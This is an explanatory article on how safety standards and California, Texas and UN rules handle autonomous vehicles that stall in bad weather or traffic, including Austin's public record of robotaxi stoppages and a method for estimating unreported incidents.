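A lidar that fails to detect a dog in falling snow may be working as designed. ISO 26262 is the main standard for malfunctions in car electronics. ISO 21448, which dates from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the system isn't good enough for the conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* places snow and ice under ISO 21448. That standard is about harm, so it has little bearing on a car that waits for a gull on an empty street, although the same stop on a fast road could be a hazard.

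A developer following UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer has to choose and defend limits such as a maximum collision rate or a maximum length of stop, because the standard doesn't set them.

On 28 April 2026, California approved rules that make a safety case compulsory, and it is phasing them in. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant for commercial deployment must name the conditions, such as snow or black ice, in which its cars can't drive reliably. It must also explain how the cars recognise weather that requires a minimal risk condition and what they do outside their ODD. If the driving system fails, the car must be able to stop safely and, as far as practicable, away from moving traffic. California DMV announced that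 the state can also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

These rules also require companies to report some stoppages, known as vehicle immobilizations. Under the California DMV's definition, a driverless car must have stopped in an active traffic lane, be unable to continue, and need someone to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. This excludes a car that waits half an hour for a gull and then leaves by itself, and one that an agent frees by suggesting a path, however long the queue behind it. The reports will therefore cover the worst breakdowns but miss many long waits. An applicant for driverless deployment must also submit a year of immobilization and hard-braking data along with its mileage, so the state can at least compare how often its cars get stuck with how often they brake hard.

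Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). From the same date, applicants for driverless testing must certify that emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds.

Federal reporting focuses on collisions, so it leaves out a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour without hitting anything. Companies have one day, five days or up to about 45 days to report a collision, depending on its severity, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

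From the end of May 2026, Texas requires companies to have state authorisation to carry passengers in self-driving cars. The Texas Tribune reported that companies must certify that their cars can obey traffic law and supply a plan for emergency responders. The state can investigate a company and suspend or revoke its authorisation. The City of Austin's list of the state's duties includes making sure that cars respond safely to system failures, but does not include collecting data on stoppages.

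United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated driving on motorways with a driver available to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must bring the car to a stop. The regulation wasn't written for empty robotaxis on streets narrowed by snow. The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation. Such regulations bind only the countries that apply them, so manufacturers have to check which rules apply in each market. The United States uses its own federal standards.

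### Austin's record of stoppages

Texas doesn't allow its cities to regulate self-driving cars, but Austin has kept a public record of problems with them since 2023. City staff compile it from other departments and residents' calls, and update it weekly. It had 230 entries by early March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune, and The Austin Chronicle later counted 248. The entries include collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police officers. Waymo accounted for 172 incidents since July 2024, and the city classed about a third of them as safety issues (Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*).

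This record can include events that California's definition would leave out. During the response to the March shooting, one Waymo blocked an ambulance. Others sat at an intersection through several cycles of the traffic light while police and firefighters spent several minutes trying to wave them through. Those cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance, The Austin Chronicle reported. If the remote agents only gave advice, California would not count this as an immobilization.

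The city doesn't verify the reports, and it leaves out incidents that people describe only on social media. Its record is probably missing many incidents, since it recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while The Texas Tribune found nearly two dozen in the federal data for Austin. If most collisions never reached the city's record, many short stoppages probably didn't either. Austin's residents still have more information than Dallas's, who have no city record of such incidents, according to Dallas Observer (2026).

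The totals alone also aren't enough to calculate a rate, because incidents increase with the number of cars and the miles they drive. A more useful record would give the start and end of each stoppage, the weather, whether the car blocked a lane and who got it moving. Companies would have to supply the mileage. Austin also gets too little snow for its record to be much help in understanding winter driving, so Denver would be a better place to start such a record.

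A city could then compare its list with the company's to estimate how many stoppages both missed. Suppose the company logs 80 stoppages, the city hears of 50, and 40 are on both lists. The company has logged 40 of the city's 50, or 80%. If it logged the same share of all stoppages, there were about 100 in total, and 10 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both lists are likely to include long blockages and miss short ones.
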